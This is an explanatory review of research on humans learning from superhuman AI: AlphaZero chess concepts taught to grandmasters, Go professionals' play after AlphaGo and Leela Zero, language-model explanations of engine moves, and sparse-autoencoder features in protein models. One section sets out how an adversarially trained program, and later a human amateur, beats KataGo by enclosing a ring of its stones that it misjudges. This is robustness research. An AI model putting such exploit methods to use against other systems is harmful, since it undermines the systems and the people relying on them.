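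That pawn is one of those that will shelter Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the values that beginners learn. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but White is lost if the pawn is still on h7.

The queen sacrifice occurs in only one of the possible continuations. In AlphaZero's main line, Black exchanges knights first and White keeps the queen. The grandmaster gave simpler reasons for the bishop move. With the pawn on h6, Black's plan of advancing another pawn to f5 is weaker, and White's pawns have a target to attack when they advance towards the king. Schut and colleagues agree that human players already use bishop moves to provoke weaknesses like this, but think the planned queen sacrifice may be new.

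In one of the two puzzles that the grandmaster solved in Phase 3, White moves a bishop to b3 so that a Black rook has to defend a pawn, and only then starts play on the other side of the board. In the other, Black moves a bishop to c6 to discourage White's pawns from advancing. Neither puzzle involves a provoked pawn or a queen sacrifice, but the examples seem to share a quiet move that restricts the opponent before the main action, an idea chess players call prophylaxis. The grandmaster may have learned when to use it in unfamiliar positions, which could still be valuable, but two extra correct answers are weak evidence. A player who learned nothing and had a one-in-three chance of solving each puzzle would gain two or more between two sets of four about 13% of the time.

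Schut and colleagues also describe a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, which was to take control of space instead of winning back lost material. In the Phase 1 puzzle, White is a pawn down and AlphaZero advances a pawn in front of its own king (33.g4). The grandmaster found this move and the general plan, but missed a later queen move that supports it. In the Phase 3 puzzle, AlphaZero advances a pawn on the far left of the board (18.a4). The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black can bring a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero keeps pushing the pawn and treats the rook on c5 as badly placed.

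Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be hard for people and need more examples. But the grandmaster had understood the plan before any teaching, so the concept may not have been new. Or the Phase 3 puzzle may have been harder. One example from each phase isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Objections and replies

The experiment had no control group. Schut and colleagues taught concepts to a weaker version of AlphaZero and compared it with students trained on random positions, but they made no such comparison with people. No grandmaster solved both sets of puzzles without the study phase, or studied AlphaZero's lines on unrelated positions. The team describes the study as a proof of concept and says that statistical conclusions need a larger one. They say the puzzles take a long time and world-class players have little time to spare, so they used it to try more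 concepts.

Without a control group, it's hard to rule out priming. After an hour of AlphaZero's solutions, a player knows that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles and may look for something strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that top players routinely search for surprising ideas and so should be less susceptible than weaker players. That is plausible, but the grandmasters often chose the natural move in Phase 1. The team also lists general habits of AlphaZero, such as switching between sides of the board and giving less weight to material. A player who noticed these habits would agree with AlphaZero more often on every concept. This would be a kind of learning from the machine, but it would not show that the vectors had isolated separate ideas.

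The puzzles may also have been easier in Phase 3. Random assignment prevents a systematic difference, but with only 12 puzzles per phase, a player could easily get a few more simple ones in Phase 3 by chance. Schut and colleagues say uneven difficulty could have affected the scores.

Another objection is that nobody can say what the concepts are. Schut and colleagues reply that a new concept might need a new word, and they avoid the problem by teaching with examples, much as chess coaches use themed puzzles. But a coach can say what the theme is, so a student can ask whether it applies to a new position. The only test for AlphaZero's concepts is whether a position satisfies the inequalities, and no player can check that.

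In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger on Lichess raises a different doubt, arguing that players often see an idea they know in a position but reject it because they miss a critical move further on. In the bishop example, a player who thinks of provoking the pawn must still look about five moves ahead to see that the queen sacrifice works with the pawn on h6 and fails with it on h7. The grandmasters' comments also fit this view, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in Phase 3 and then played something else. Schut and colleagues call this overthinking and suggest that the players had learned the concept but fell back on familiar strategies. The players might equally have been unable to calculate whether the move worked.

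This view explains the low scores in Phase 1 better than it explains the improvement. Nobody becomes much better at calculating by studying for an hour, so if the improvement is real, it has some other cause. Schut and colleagues accept that computing power cannot be transferred, but say that a machine can use it to find ideas that people can learn. Some of their puzzles may not teach such an idea, though. In one, a grandmaster would have been "really worried" to keep the queens on the board, and AlphaZero's move was safe only because of a tactic that the grandmaster found hard to spot.

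### A control group that would separate the explanations

A controlled version of the grandmaster study could follow the design in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). Learners practised two basic chess tactics, forks and pins, with a program recommending the best moves. Some learners got no explanation of the moves, some got explanations they could act on, and some got placebos, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. All of them then took a test. The placebo group was meant to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving an explanation at all.

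For AlphaZero's concepts, the placebo would be lines from random AlphaZero positions that grandmasters find equally surprising. A further group would study nothing between the two sets of puzzles. Everyone would then solve puzzles on the concept that the first group had studied, and on another concept that nobody had studied. Each puzzle would appear in Phase 1 for half of the players and in Phase 3 for the other half, which cancels out differences in difficulty. The possible causes of a gain predict different results:

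| Cause of the gain | Studied concept, tested on the same concept | Studied concept, tested on another | Studied random AlphaZero lines | Studied nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the specific concept | Gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Looking for strange moves, or learning AlphaZero's general style | Gain | Gain | Gain | No gain |
| Practice at solving such puzzles | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |

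To test the blogger's view, researchers could ask players, before they calculate, to list the moves they are considering. If players often list AlphaZero's move in Phase 1 and then reject it, they already had the idea. Schut and colleagues asked their grandmasters for either a move or a ranked list of candidates, so some of this evidence may already exist in the private records. Graders of the written comments should not know which group or phase an answer came from.

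Such an experiment would not need to be very large. If untaught players stayed at 25% and taught players reached 47%, about 70 answers per group, or six players solving 12 puzzles each, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because answers from the same player are not independent. Players below the top level would be easier to recruit, but Schut and colleagues chose world-class players because they expected that only people at the limits of chess knowledge could learn something beyond it.

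### Explaining machine strategies in words

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) later tested whether written explanations help people play an engine's moves. Thirty university students were given puzzles from a children's book of chess tactics. They solved some without help, some with the book's solution and some with a description that o3, an OpenAI language model, had written from Stockfish's best moves. Stockfish then estimated the chance of winning from the final position. On this scale, a one-pawn advantage is about 0.59, and perfect play on these puzzles would have scored 0.722.

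The researchers used two kinds of opponent. One always played the engine's best reply. For the other, they tried three strong replies at each turn and continued with the one the student handled worst, which tested whether the student understood the plan well enough to adapt it.

| Help given to the students | Best reply only | Worst of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Book's solution | 0.573 | 0.531 |
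| Language model's description | 0.604 | 0.513 |

Both kinds of explanation helped. Students scored slightly higher with the language model's descriptions when the opponent played the expected moves, and slightly higher with the book's solutions when the opponent deviated. Their scores varied by about 0.12 around each average, so these differences may be due to chance. The students could also read each description while solving the puzzle it described, so the experiment shows that words can communicate a plan, but not whether the students could use the idea elsewhere.

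Cui and colleagues also tested language models as players, giving them hints that only named the relevant concepts, such as a fork or king safety. With these hints, o3's score went from 0.622 to 0.611, compared with 0.851 when Stockfish's moves were written out. A weaker model improved from 0.195 to 0.320 with the names and to 0.602 with the moves. If people are similar, naming AlphaZero's concepts would not be enough to make the concepts useful, because players also need to know which moves carry them out.

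The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that concepts chosen by testing them on a machine will suit people. Against the more difficult opponent, o3 gained more from the language model's descriptions than from the book's, while the human students gained slightly more from the book's. Schut and colleagues chose their concepts partly by how well an early version of AlphaZero could learn them, and they warn that the concepts people can learn may be different.

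BinProp, Press and Golubev's method from October 2026, addresses the complaint that nobody can say what a machine's concepts are. Its explanations consist of motifs, the readable yes-or-no rules described in the previous section. Press and Golubev gave the language models four positions that followed a good move and four that followed a weaker one, then tested the models' motifs on 24 other positions. When they asked Claude Fable 5 directly for an explanation, one of its motifs was that White had a queen on d1 and Black had one on a5, and it scored zero. One of GPT-5.5's motifs, that an advanced White bishop attacked a square next to Black's king, scored 87.5%.

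The method also worked in Go, where its best average was 31.4%, against 29.6% in chess. To check whether higher-scoring motifs contain more useful chess knowledge, Press and Golubev built simple programs for judging positions, each from a set of ten motifs. When choosing the better of two continuations, programs built from higher-scoring sets more often picked the same one as Stockfish, with a correlation of 0.66.

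The fifteen titled players who compared BinProp's explanations with the direct ones did not agree much. When two of them judged the same pair, they chose the same explanation 63% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. On the questions where everyone agreed, they preferred BinProp's explanation in 74.6% of answers, but the confidence interval runs from 48.4% to 94.7%. The players judged only which explanation was better. Nobody has tested whether reading BinProp's explanations makes people choose better moves.

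### A controlled test of learning from a machine

The strongest evidence that people can learn a strategy from a machine and keep it comes from a game much simpler than chess. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,155 people online to find paths through small networks. Each player made ten moves, and each move won or lost points. A player who avoided every loss could gain at most 200 points per move, or 2,000 in total. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 early on, which opened up seven moves worth 400 each, for a maximum of 2,650 points. The researchers expected people to miss this strategy because people tend to avoid losses.

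The experiment had 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 groups, three of the first eight players were programs that had learned the game by trial and error, while the other 15 groups contained only people. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, watched and copied that player's moves, and then tried the same network alone. The learners did not know whether their teacher was a person or a program. Every player later faced new networks, so memorising a path would not help.

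None of the 195 people in the first generation found the best strategy. In the human-only groups, one of 600 people found it, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups that mixed people and machines, 90% of the second generation chose a machine as their teacher. In 9 of these 15 groups, people in every later generation used the strategy, even after the machines had gone. In the other 6, people learned it and then lost it. Later generations of the mixed groups scored about 309 points more on average than the same generations of the human-only groups, and still about 229 points more in the last generation.

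In each later generation of the mixed groups, 30% to 50% of people also explained in writing that they deliberately accepted losses, while almost nobody in the groups without machines did. Three people classified the explanations without knowing which group each came from. Because the human-only groups also learned from their best players, Brinkmann and colleagues can attribute the difference to the machines' strategy, which Schut and colleagues could not do.

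But the strategy fits in one sentence, and the researchers designed the game so that the strategy would be hard to find but easy to copy. They excluded the roughly 9% of networks where chasing immediate gains worked better than accepting losses. In pilot tests, people found simple strategies without help and could not learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts among people only if it is hard for them to find, easy enough to pass on and visibly better. AlphaZero's chess concepts may well be too hard to pass on. The grandmaster experiment did not test whether the players remembered the concepts a month later or could teach them to others.

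Professional chess players have absorbed some ideas from engines more easily than others. Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, studied 271 hours of tournament commentary, along with interviews and forums. Grandmasters used to regard early pawn advances at the edges of the board as slow and weakening, but they adopted them almost immediately after AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero made them often and successfully. This idea is easy to see in a game and to describe. Players also memorise long opening sequences from engines, but Anicker reports that they often understand these poorly and make mistakes soon after an opponent departs from them.

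## Go: what players learned from watching the machine

Professional Go offers a much larger test of learning from a machine than the four chess grandmasters did. Within two years of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016, any professional could download a program stronger than every human player and study with it daily. Players learned from its recommended moves, estimated chances of winning and likely continuations, and did not need access to its internals. Tournaments forbid using these programs during a match, so the moves in official games show what players had learned beforehand. Records of professional games go back decades, so researchers can compare play before and after the programs arrived.

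### Better moves after 2016

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo to score the quality of each move. KataGo picked its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance and the professional's gives 49%, the score is 97.

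A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. A game that leaves all recorded sequences at move 10 scores 50, and one that does so at move 25 scores 35. Novelty tends to fall over time, because every new game adds to the recorded sequences.

Shin and colleagues found that, after allowing for differences between players, the quality of moves changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Novelty also increased sharply. Before the programs arrived, the first new move of a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, because first new moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

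These figures give little support to the idea in the paper's title that AI improved play by increasing novelty. The first new move in each game is only one of about 60 moves analysed, so these moves account for about 3% of the total gain. New moves could have led to positions that were easier to play well, but the analysis does not test this. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

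A sudden rise after 66 flat years is hard to explain by slow changes such as better teaching. But the timing alone can't rule out some other event in 2016 or 2017, so Choi, Kang and colleagues added several comparisons in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023). They used Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successor, to judge the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. They compared moves made before and after February 2017, when an earlier program, Leela, became the first publicly available one to surpass professionals. Before then, a professional's move reduced their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, and the improvement grew each quarter.

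Choi and colleagues found no such gain after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals, so just having a computer to practise with does not explain the improvement. Players in China and South Korea also improved more than players in Japan, where AlphaGo played no match and professionals adopted the programs more slowly.

Judging moves with a program is a problem because the players had studied with similar programs. A player who imitated Leela Zero would score better with Leela Zero even if the moves it favored were no more likely to win. Game results provide an independent check. Players below the median age of about 27 improved more than older players, and their win rate against them rose from 53.1% in 2015–2016 to 58.5% in 2017–2019. Choi and colleagues estimate that better opening moves account for about a fifth of the younger players' increased chance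 of winning. At least some of the moves that the program rated as better therefore seem to have helped win games.

Cheating is another possible cause. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional used a program during an online match and later confessed. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) found that her first 50 moves lost an average of 1.02 points in that match, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 games. But the general improvement began years before the pandemic moved tournaments online, so cheating cannot explain most of it.

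### Seeing the moves or seeing the evaluations

The public could see only AlphaGo's moves. DeepMind released 50 games that the program had played against itself, and professionals argued over the reasons for its choices. With Leela Zero, released in October 2017, and a companion tool, players could see several candidate moves for any position, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the moves likely to follow. A player who disagreed could try another move and see how the program would exploit it.

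Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used the gap of about 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release. They analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. Average move quality barely changed after AlphaGo's victory but clearly improved after Leela Zero's release. A comparison group of players on compulsory military service, who had no regular access to the programs for at least six months, did not improve.

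The 2020 version of the study estimates that after Leela Zero's release, the loss from players' moves fell by 0.28 points more for those with access than for those in the military, with a standard error of 0.09. Military service might have held players back for other reasons, such as less time to practise. As a check, the study compared players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, with those who did not, and found no clear difference.

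Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people need to see a machine's reasoning to learn from it. The comparison with soldiers is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the estimate for the period between AlphaGo and Leela Zero is imprecise. The estimated benefit was 0.08 points (standard error 0.13), with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 0.19 to a gain of about 0.34, so the benefit could have been as large as the one after Leela Zero's release.

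The two programs also differed in how much feedback they gave. AlphaGo left a small collection of games, whereas Leela Zero could evaluate every move of a player's own games, as often as the player wanted. The extra feedback could explain the gain even if nobody followed the program's reasoning. Leela Zero shows numbers and sample continuations rather than reasons in the usual sense, so the player has to work out why one move is better.

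Choi and colleagues found that professionals of every strength improved. The loss in winning probability per move fell by up to 49.3% for the weakest fifth of players and up to 44.8% for the strongest tenth. Chess computers had helped a narrower group. According to Choi and colleagues, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied about 20,000 chess players between 1970 and 2000, using the fact that Western Europeans had access to chess computers from 1977 and Soviet players only from 1989. Those computers were weaker than the best chess players, whereas the Go programs were stronger than even the best professionals. The chess computers helped players who were weaker than the machine, mainly by standing in for human training partners, who were scarce.

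### Fewer corner patterns

Go players learn joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner that give both sides a fair result. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo, trained for 40 days without human games. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says that during this training it rediscovered the joseki that people play. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study.

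Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, measured how widely this kind of change spread. They found 80,952 different patterns in the first eight alternating moves in a corner across 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The pattern that became most popular after 2017 had almost never appeared before, and its share soon reached 18.7%. The programs also rated the new patterns as fairer to both players than the old ones.

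Variety fell at the same time. The four most common patterns had made up 8–13% of the total for about 15 years, and their share then rose to as much as 37%. Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the patterns' shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index for professional Go rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, the same loss of variety as going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. With 200 patterns, each has a share of 0.005, so the index is 200 × 0.005² = 0.005. With 20, each has a share of 0.05, so the index is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05.

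The strongest players converged the most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that stronger players better understand why the program's patterns work. That is possible, but the shares measure only what people play, and top professionals might have spent more time memorising.

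Other measures of variety did not fall. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied the first two moves of 118,348 human games played from 1600 to 2024. Variety in these moves reached its lowest point in 2012, before the programs arrived, and rose moderately around 2016. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level. Beheim describes the disruption as modest and short-lived. Because the study covers only the first two moves, it provides little evidence about corner patterns that take eight.

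The rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found could also have happened if players were using fewer corner patterns. If players chose from only 20 patterns in each of the four corners, there would still be 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations. And when players abandon old patterns for new ones, they soon reach sequences that nobody has recorded, even if everyone has adopted the same new patterns. Shin and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding to the earlier records 600,000 moves from games that a program played against itself, and novelty still rose. But those games can have covered only a small part of what professionals saw in private study.

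### Copying and understanding

A player can improve by memorising a program's moves or by learning principles that apply to unfamiliar positions. Shin and colleagues tested in 2023 whether memory alone could explain the higher quality. Quality rose in each test, but none of them rules out memory completely:

| Moves tested | Why a gain suggests understanding | How memory could still produce it |
|---|---|---|
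| Moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total | The player was not repeating KataGo's best move | The player may have memorised another program's choice, or a move almost as good |
| Moves 21 to 50 | By move 21, 99% of games have left every recorded sequence | A memorised corner pattern can occur in a position that is new as a whole |
| The reply when an opponent first departs from KataGo's choice | The player has left the sequence that both might have memorised | Players can also study replies to common departures |

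There is direct evidence that some players learned particular moves. Choi and colleagues counted how often professionals played Leela Zero's first choice, or one of its top three or top five. After 2017, younger players pulled ahead of older ones by 3.1 percentage points on the first choice but by only 1.8 points on the top five. Players who had learned to judge positions better might be expected to choose good alternatives more often too, so the result fits memorising the best move better, although better judgement would also lead them to that move more often.

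The middle game is a better test of understanding, because stones from different corners meet there and no two games are alike. In the 2021 study, each player's first 50 moves improved (to about move 100 of the game), but the next 90 did not. The researchers suggest that later positions may be too complex and varied for players to learn general lessons from them.

The differences between age groups show a similar decline. Younger players improved by 0.203 points more than older ones over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 points when Choi and colleagues counted the first 180. If every game lasted that long, the extra improvement after move 30 would be:

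(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02 points per move

This is about a tenth of the difference in the opening. It measures only how much more the younger players improved, so both groups could have improved equally in the middle game without changing it.

Players' improvement seems to extend beyond memorised openings but fade as the game goes on. They probably learned general judgements about the early game, such as which areas matter most and when to leave a corner unfinished. These judgements can carry over to new positions, while later fights depend more on calculating particular moves.

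In the 2025 study, Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the corner patterns and more on later moves, so a gain in the middle game might come from having longer to think rather than from better understanding. A fairer test would give players unfamiliar middle-game positions, with the same time limit, before and after they study with a program. Like the grandmaster study, it would need a control group.

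### More complicated middle games

Players may also have changed how they play the middle game without making better moves. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured tension, their term for how strongly the fights on different parts of the board depend on one another.

For each position, KataGo predicts who will end up owning each point on the board. The researchers add a stone at a random empty point, record how the prediction changes, and repeat this many times. They then calculate the strength of the link between two areas i and j, each either a connected group of stones or a contested empty region:

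w(i, j) = F(d) × |average of Δᵢ Δⱼ| × √(Eᵢ Eⱼ) / 19

The Δ terms are the changes in predicted ownership of the two areas, so the link is strong if the same stone tends to affect both. F(d) shrinks as the distance d between the areas grows. The E terms adjust for the size of a region and for a group's liberties, the empty points next to its stones. The tension of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these links. It grows when many areas are linked together, not simply when there are more fights. Two areas joined by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1. Three areas all joined to each other by such links have a tension of 2, but three separate pairs have a tension of 1.

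Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves, using about 150 professional games for each four-year period from 1980 to 2026. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, then rose to a peak in 2016–2019 and settled at a higher level than before. A straight line through the periods explains 64% of the variation (p = 0.002). General improvement would not produce this rise, because in a separate set of games tension fell steadily from beginners to strong amateurs. Beginners create tension by fighting at close quarters and losing many stones.

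The researchers attribute the increase to learning from programs, and note that it began around the time of early ones such as Crazy Stone. But Crazy Stone was still far weaker than professionals in 2015, and Choi and colleagues found that its release that year did not improve professional play. Something else probably started the rise and may have continued to drive it after 2016. The straight line does not show whether the trend became steeper after AlphaGo. Comparing countries that adopted the programs early with those that adopted them late, as Choi and colleagues did for move quality, would be more informative.

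If AI did encourage more complicated games, players may have improved somewhat even though the quality of their middle-game moves stayed flat up to 2020. They would have been making equally good moves in harder positions. Researchers could check this by comparing the quality of moves in equally tense positions before and after 2016.

### A shape that Go programs misjudge

KataGo fell into this trap repeatedly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although ordinary amateurs could beat the program.

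The attacking program builds a small, safe group inside KataGo's area. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside. KataGo keeps rating its position as winning until it is too late to save the ring, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur who worked with the team, learned the method from the attacking program's games. In early 2023 he beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. His wins made it unusually easy to check that a person had learned from a machine's outputs. People could also describe the plan in a few sentences, and KataGo kept making the same mistake.

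The weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried training on positions that contain the ring, training against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the ring.

Such rings are rare in ordinary games, so they probably have little effect on the average quality scores for professional play. They matter more to a student who treats every evaluation as a fact. KataGo can report a high chance of winning when it is about to lose the ring, and the student can't tell from the number that it is wrong. Consulting a second program is only a partial check, because the attack developed against KataGo also won some games against Leela Zero. Two programs that learned by playing themselves can share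 a mistake, so their agreement on a surprising move is not independent evidence that the move is good.

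## Protein language models: catalogues of features and the search for unknown biology

A Go program outputs moves, which a player can copy and try out, but a protein model mostly outputs numbers, such as the probability of a certain amino acid (one of the 20 standard units that make up proteins) at a certain position. These numbers can be right for thousands of proteins without giving a biologist any rule to learn. Several research groups have therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of protein models and published long lists of the features they found. The lists contain a great deal of biology, but it is hard to find anything in them that biologists did not already know.

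### Training on hidden amino acids

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in the chain. To train a protein language model, engineers hide some of the letters, and the model outputs a probability for each of the 20 possibilities at every hidden position. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce this number:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct amino acid at hidden position i. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 20 amino acids gives the correct one 1/20, for a loss of 3.00. If it gives the correct one 0.5 every time, the loss is 0.69. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI for Biologists* that this training needs no labels from people, which suits a field with hundreds of millions of sequences and few laboratory measurements.

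The loss can fall because evolution has left regularities in the sequences. For example, two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, so one helps to predict the other. Yoo's *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology* describes a test of this on ESMC, a family of models from late 2024. Researchers trained a simple probe on 20 examples to predict, from a model's internals alone, which parts of a protein touch despite being far apart in the sequence. The probe's precision on 20,775 other examples was higher for larger models, although the models had been trained only on sequences, not structures.

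The same probabilities can score mutations. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the glycine found at a position and 0.002 to tryptophan, replacing the glycine with tryptophan makes the sequence 300 times less plausible and probably harms the protein. Nobody can estimate this by reading the sequence, so in that sense the models outperform people.

Their lead over the software biologists already use is smaller. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, sorted 974 microbial enzymes into 161 classes. BLASTp, the standard program for looking up similar sequences, chose the right class for 80.5% of them. A simple classifier that used only the list of each protein's most active ESMC features was right for 78.9%, and one that also used the strength of those features was right for 85.6%. For the 123 enzymes with no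 relative that BLASTp could find, the first classifier had the right class among its top five guesses 62.1% of the time, so the model holds some information that a search for similar sequences misses.

### Matching a feature to a label

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, an earlier model in the same family as ESMC. Their version of ESM-2 had only 8 million parameters, in six layers of 320 neurons each, and they trained an autoencoder with 10,240 features for each layer. They then compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a reviewed protein database that labels binding sites, chemical modifications and domains (stretches of a protein that fold or work as a unit). In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched a label, and up to 143 of the 433 labels tested matched a feature. By comparison, at most 46 neurons in a layer matched a label, and at most 15 labels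 matched a neuron.

Some of the difference between 2,548 features and 46 neurons arises because there are more features to match. The matches make up 25% of the 10,240 features and 14% of the 320 neurons. The wider range of labels that the features match is better evidence that the autoencoder separates concepts that are mixed together in the neurons. Simon and Zou also trained autoencoders on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Those autoencoders found hundreds of features for single types of amino acid but none for the biological labels, so the matches to those labels depend on what ESM-2 learned.

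A match means that a feature's F1 score for a label was above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000. The researchers changed the usual way of calculating F1 because a feature often marks only a small part of what a label covers:

precision = marked amino acids that have the label / all marked amino acids

recall = labelled domains with at least one marked amino acid / all labelled domains

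F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One feature marks two amino acids in each of the 45 tyrosine recombinases (a family of enzymes) in the test set, and nothing else, so its precision is 90 / 90 = 1. The tyrosine recombinase domains together contain about 8,200 labelled amino acids. If recall were calculated by amino acid, it would be 90 / 8,200, or 0.011, and F1 would be 0.02. Calculated by domain, recall is 45 / 45 = 1 and F1 is 1.

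The change is reasonable, because the feature picks out tyrosine recombinases perfectly. But the change also lets a feature match the label of a whole domain by marking one amino acid in it. In the layers with the most matches, there may be around 18 features for each matched label, many of them marking different parts of the same thing. For example, Simon and Zou found three features that mark slightly different places in the binding site of kinases, a large family of enzymes.

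Matching doesn't show that ESM-2 uses a feature. To test that, the researchers took three features that are active on every third amino acid in proteins like collagen, where glycine occurs at every third position. When they increased each feature at a single glycine, the model gave a higher probability to glycine three positions further on. Increasing features for glycine in general affected only the changed position. So in this simple case, at least, the model uses the repeating pattern, which biologists already knew about.

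### Why matching rewards rediscovery

Suppose the recombinase feature also marked two amino acids in each of 15 other tyrosine recombinases that nobody had labelled. The feature would be right about all 60 proteins, but the calculation would count the 30 additional amino acids as errors, so precision would fall to 90 / 120 = 0.75 and F1 to 0.86. A feature that marked a kind of site no biologist had ever described would score zero, the same as noise, because none of the amino acids it marked would have a label for that site.

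The score can therefore show that an autoencoder works, but it only measures agreement with what people have already recorded. Across the layers of ESM-2, Swiss-Prot labels fit fewer than 20% of the features. The rest could be new biology, known biology that the database doesn't cover, or patterns with no biological meaning. Databases cover some subjects thinly. For example, *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database had only about 350 curated motifs, or short functional patterns, as of 2025.

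### Larger catalogues

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found that ESM-2 represents a protein with a mixture of general features and features specific to one protein family. The family-specific features are more like stored information about each family than general rules, which fits the evidence, cited by Simon and Zou, that these models mostly store patterns of linked mutations and not the physics of folding. They also trained probes on the features to predict how well proteins withstand heat and where in the cell they end up. The probes picked out sequence patterns that biologists already knew to affect these properties.

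In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) had Claude, Anthropic's language model, compare the features with what biologists know about each protein and describe the features in plain English. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, the features most often corresponded to protein families and certain functions, such as metabolic processes. Gujral told MIT News that people might learn new biology by looking inside these models once they become much more powerful.

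Researchers have also trained autoencoders on much larger models. In May 2026, the non-profit biomedical research organisation Biohub released a set of autoencoders for ESMC (Biohub, 2026). The largest version of ESMC has 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, which by Yoo's count is about 56 times as many as ESM-2. Biohub's main autoencoder reads layer 60 of the model's 80 layers and has 16,384 features, of which at most 64 are active for each amino acid. Biohub used it to build the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins arranged by the model's representations.

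Engineers choose the number of features, so it does not measure how many ideas the model contains. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* offers lists of 8,192 to 131,072 features for the same layer. A short list may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a longer one may have separate features for zinc, iron and calcium.

Software agents running OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a description of each of the 16,384 features. According to Yoo, they proposed a description from the proteins where a feature was most active, tested it on held-out proteins, and revised it. Hu and colleagues list how many descriptions fall into each of 11 categories, including 3,096 for structural motifs, 2,984 for binding sites and 1,189 for catalysis. The 11 categories total 16,113 descriptions, or 98% of the features, and none is for features that nobody understands.

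An agent asked to describe a feature will nearly always produce a description, and broad categories like "structural motif" can cover almost anything. The agents' descriptions are therefore weak evidence that the larger ESMC's features are much easier to understand than those of the small ESM-2, fewer than a fifth of which fit Swiss-Prot labels. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* explains that the agents' pipeline "maps features onto known biology from protein databases". If ESMC has a feature for something unknown, this process will tend to label it as the most similar known concept.

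### Candidates for new biology

Simon and Zou looked at cases where a feature marked a protein that lacked the expected label, and they describe three:

- One feature marks an amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif. It was strongly active on one protein without that label, and InterPro, another database, lists the motif for the protein.
- Another feature marks peptidase S1 domains, which belong to a family of protein-cutting enzymes. InterPro also lists this domain for a protein that Swiss-Prot had left unlabelled.
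- A third suggests where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. The researchers inferred the positions from one similar protein with labelled binding sites, and they say that the suggestion needs further work to validate.

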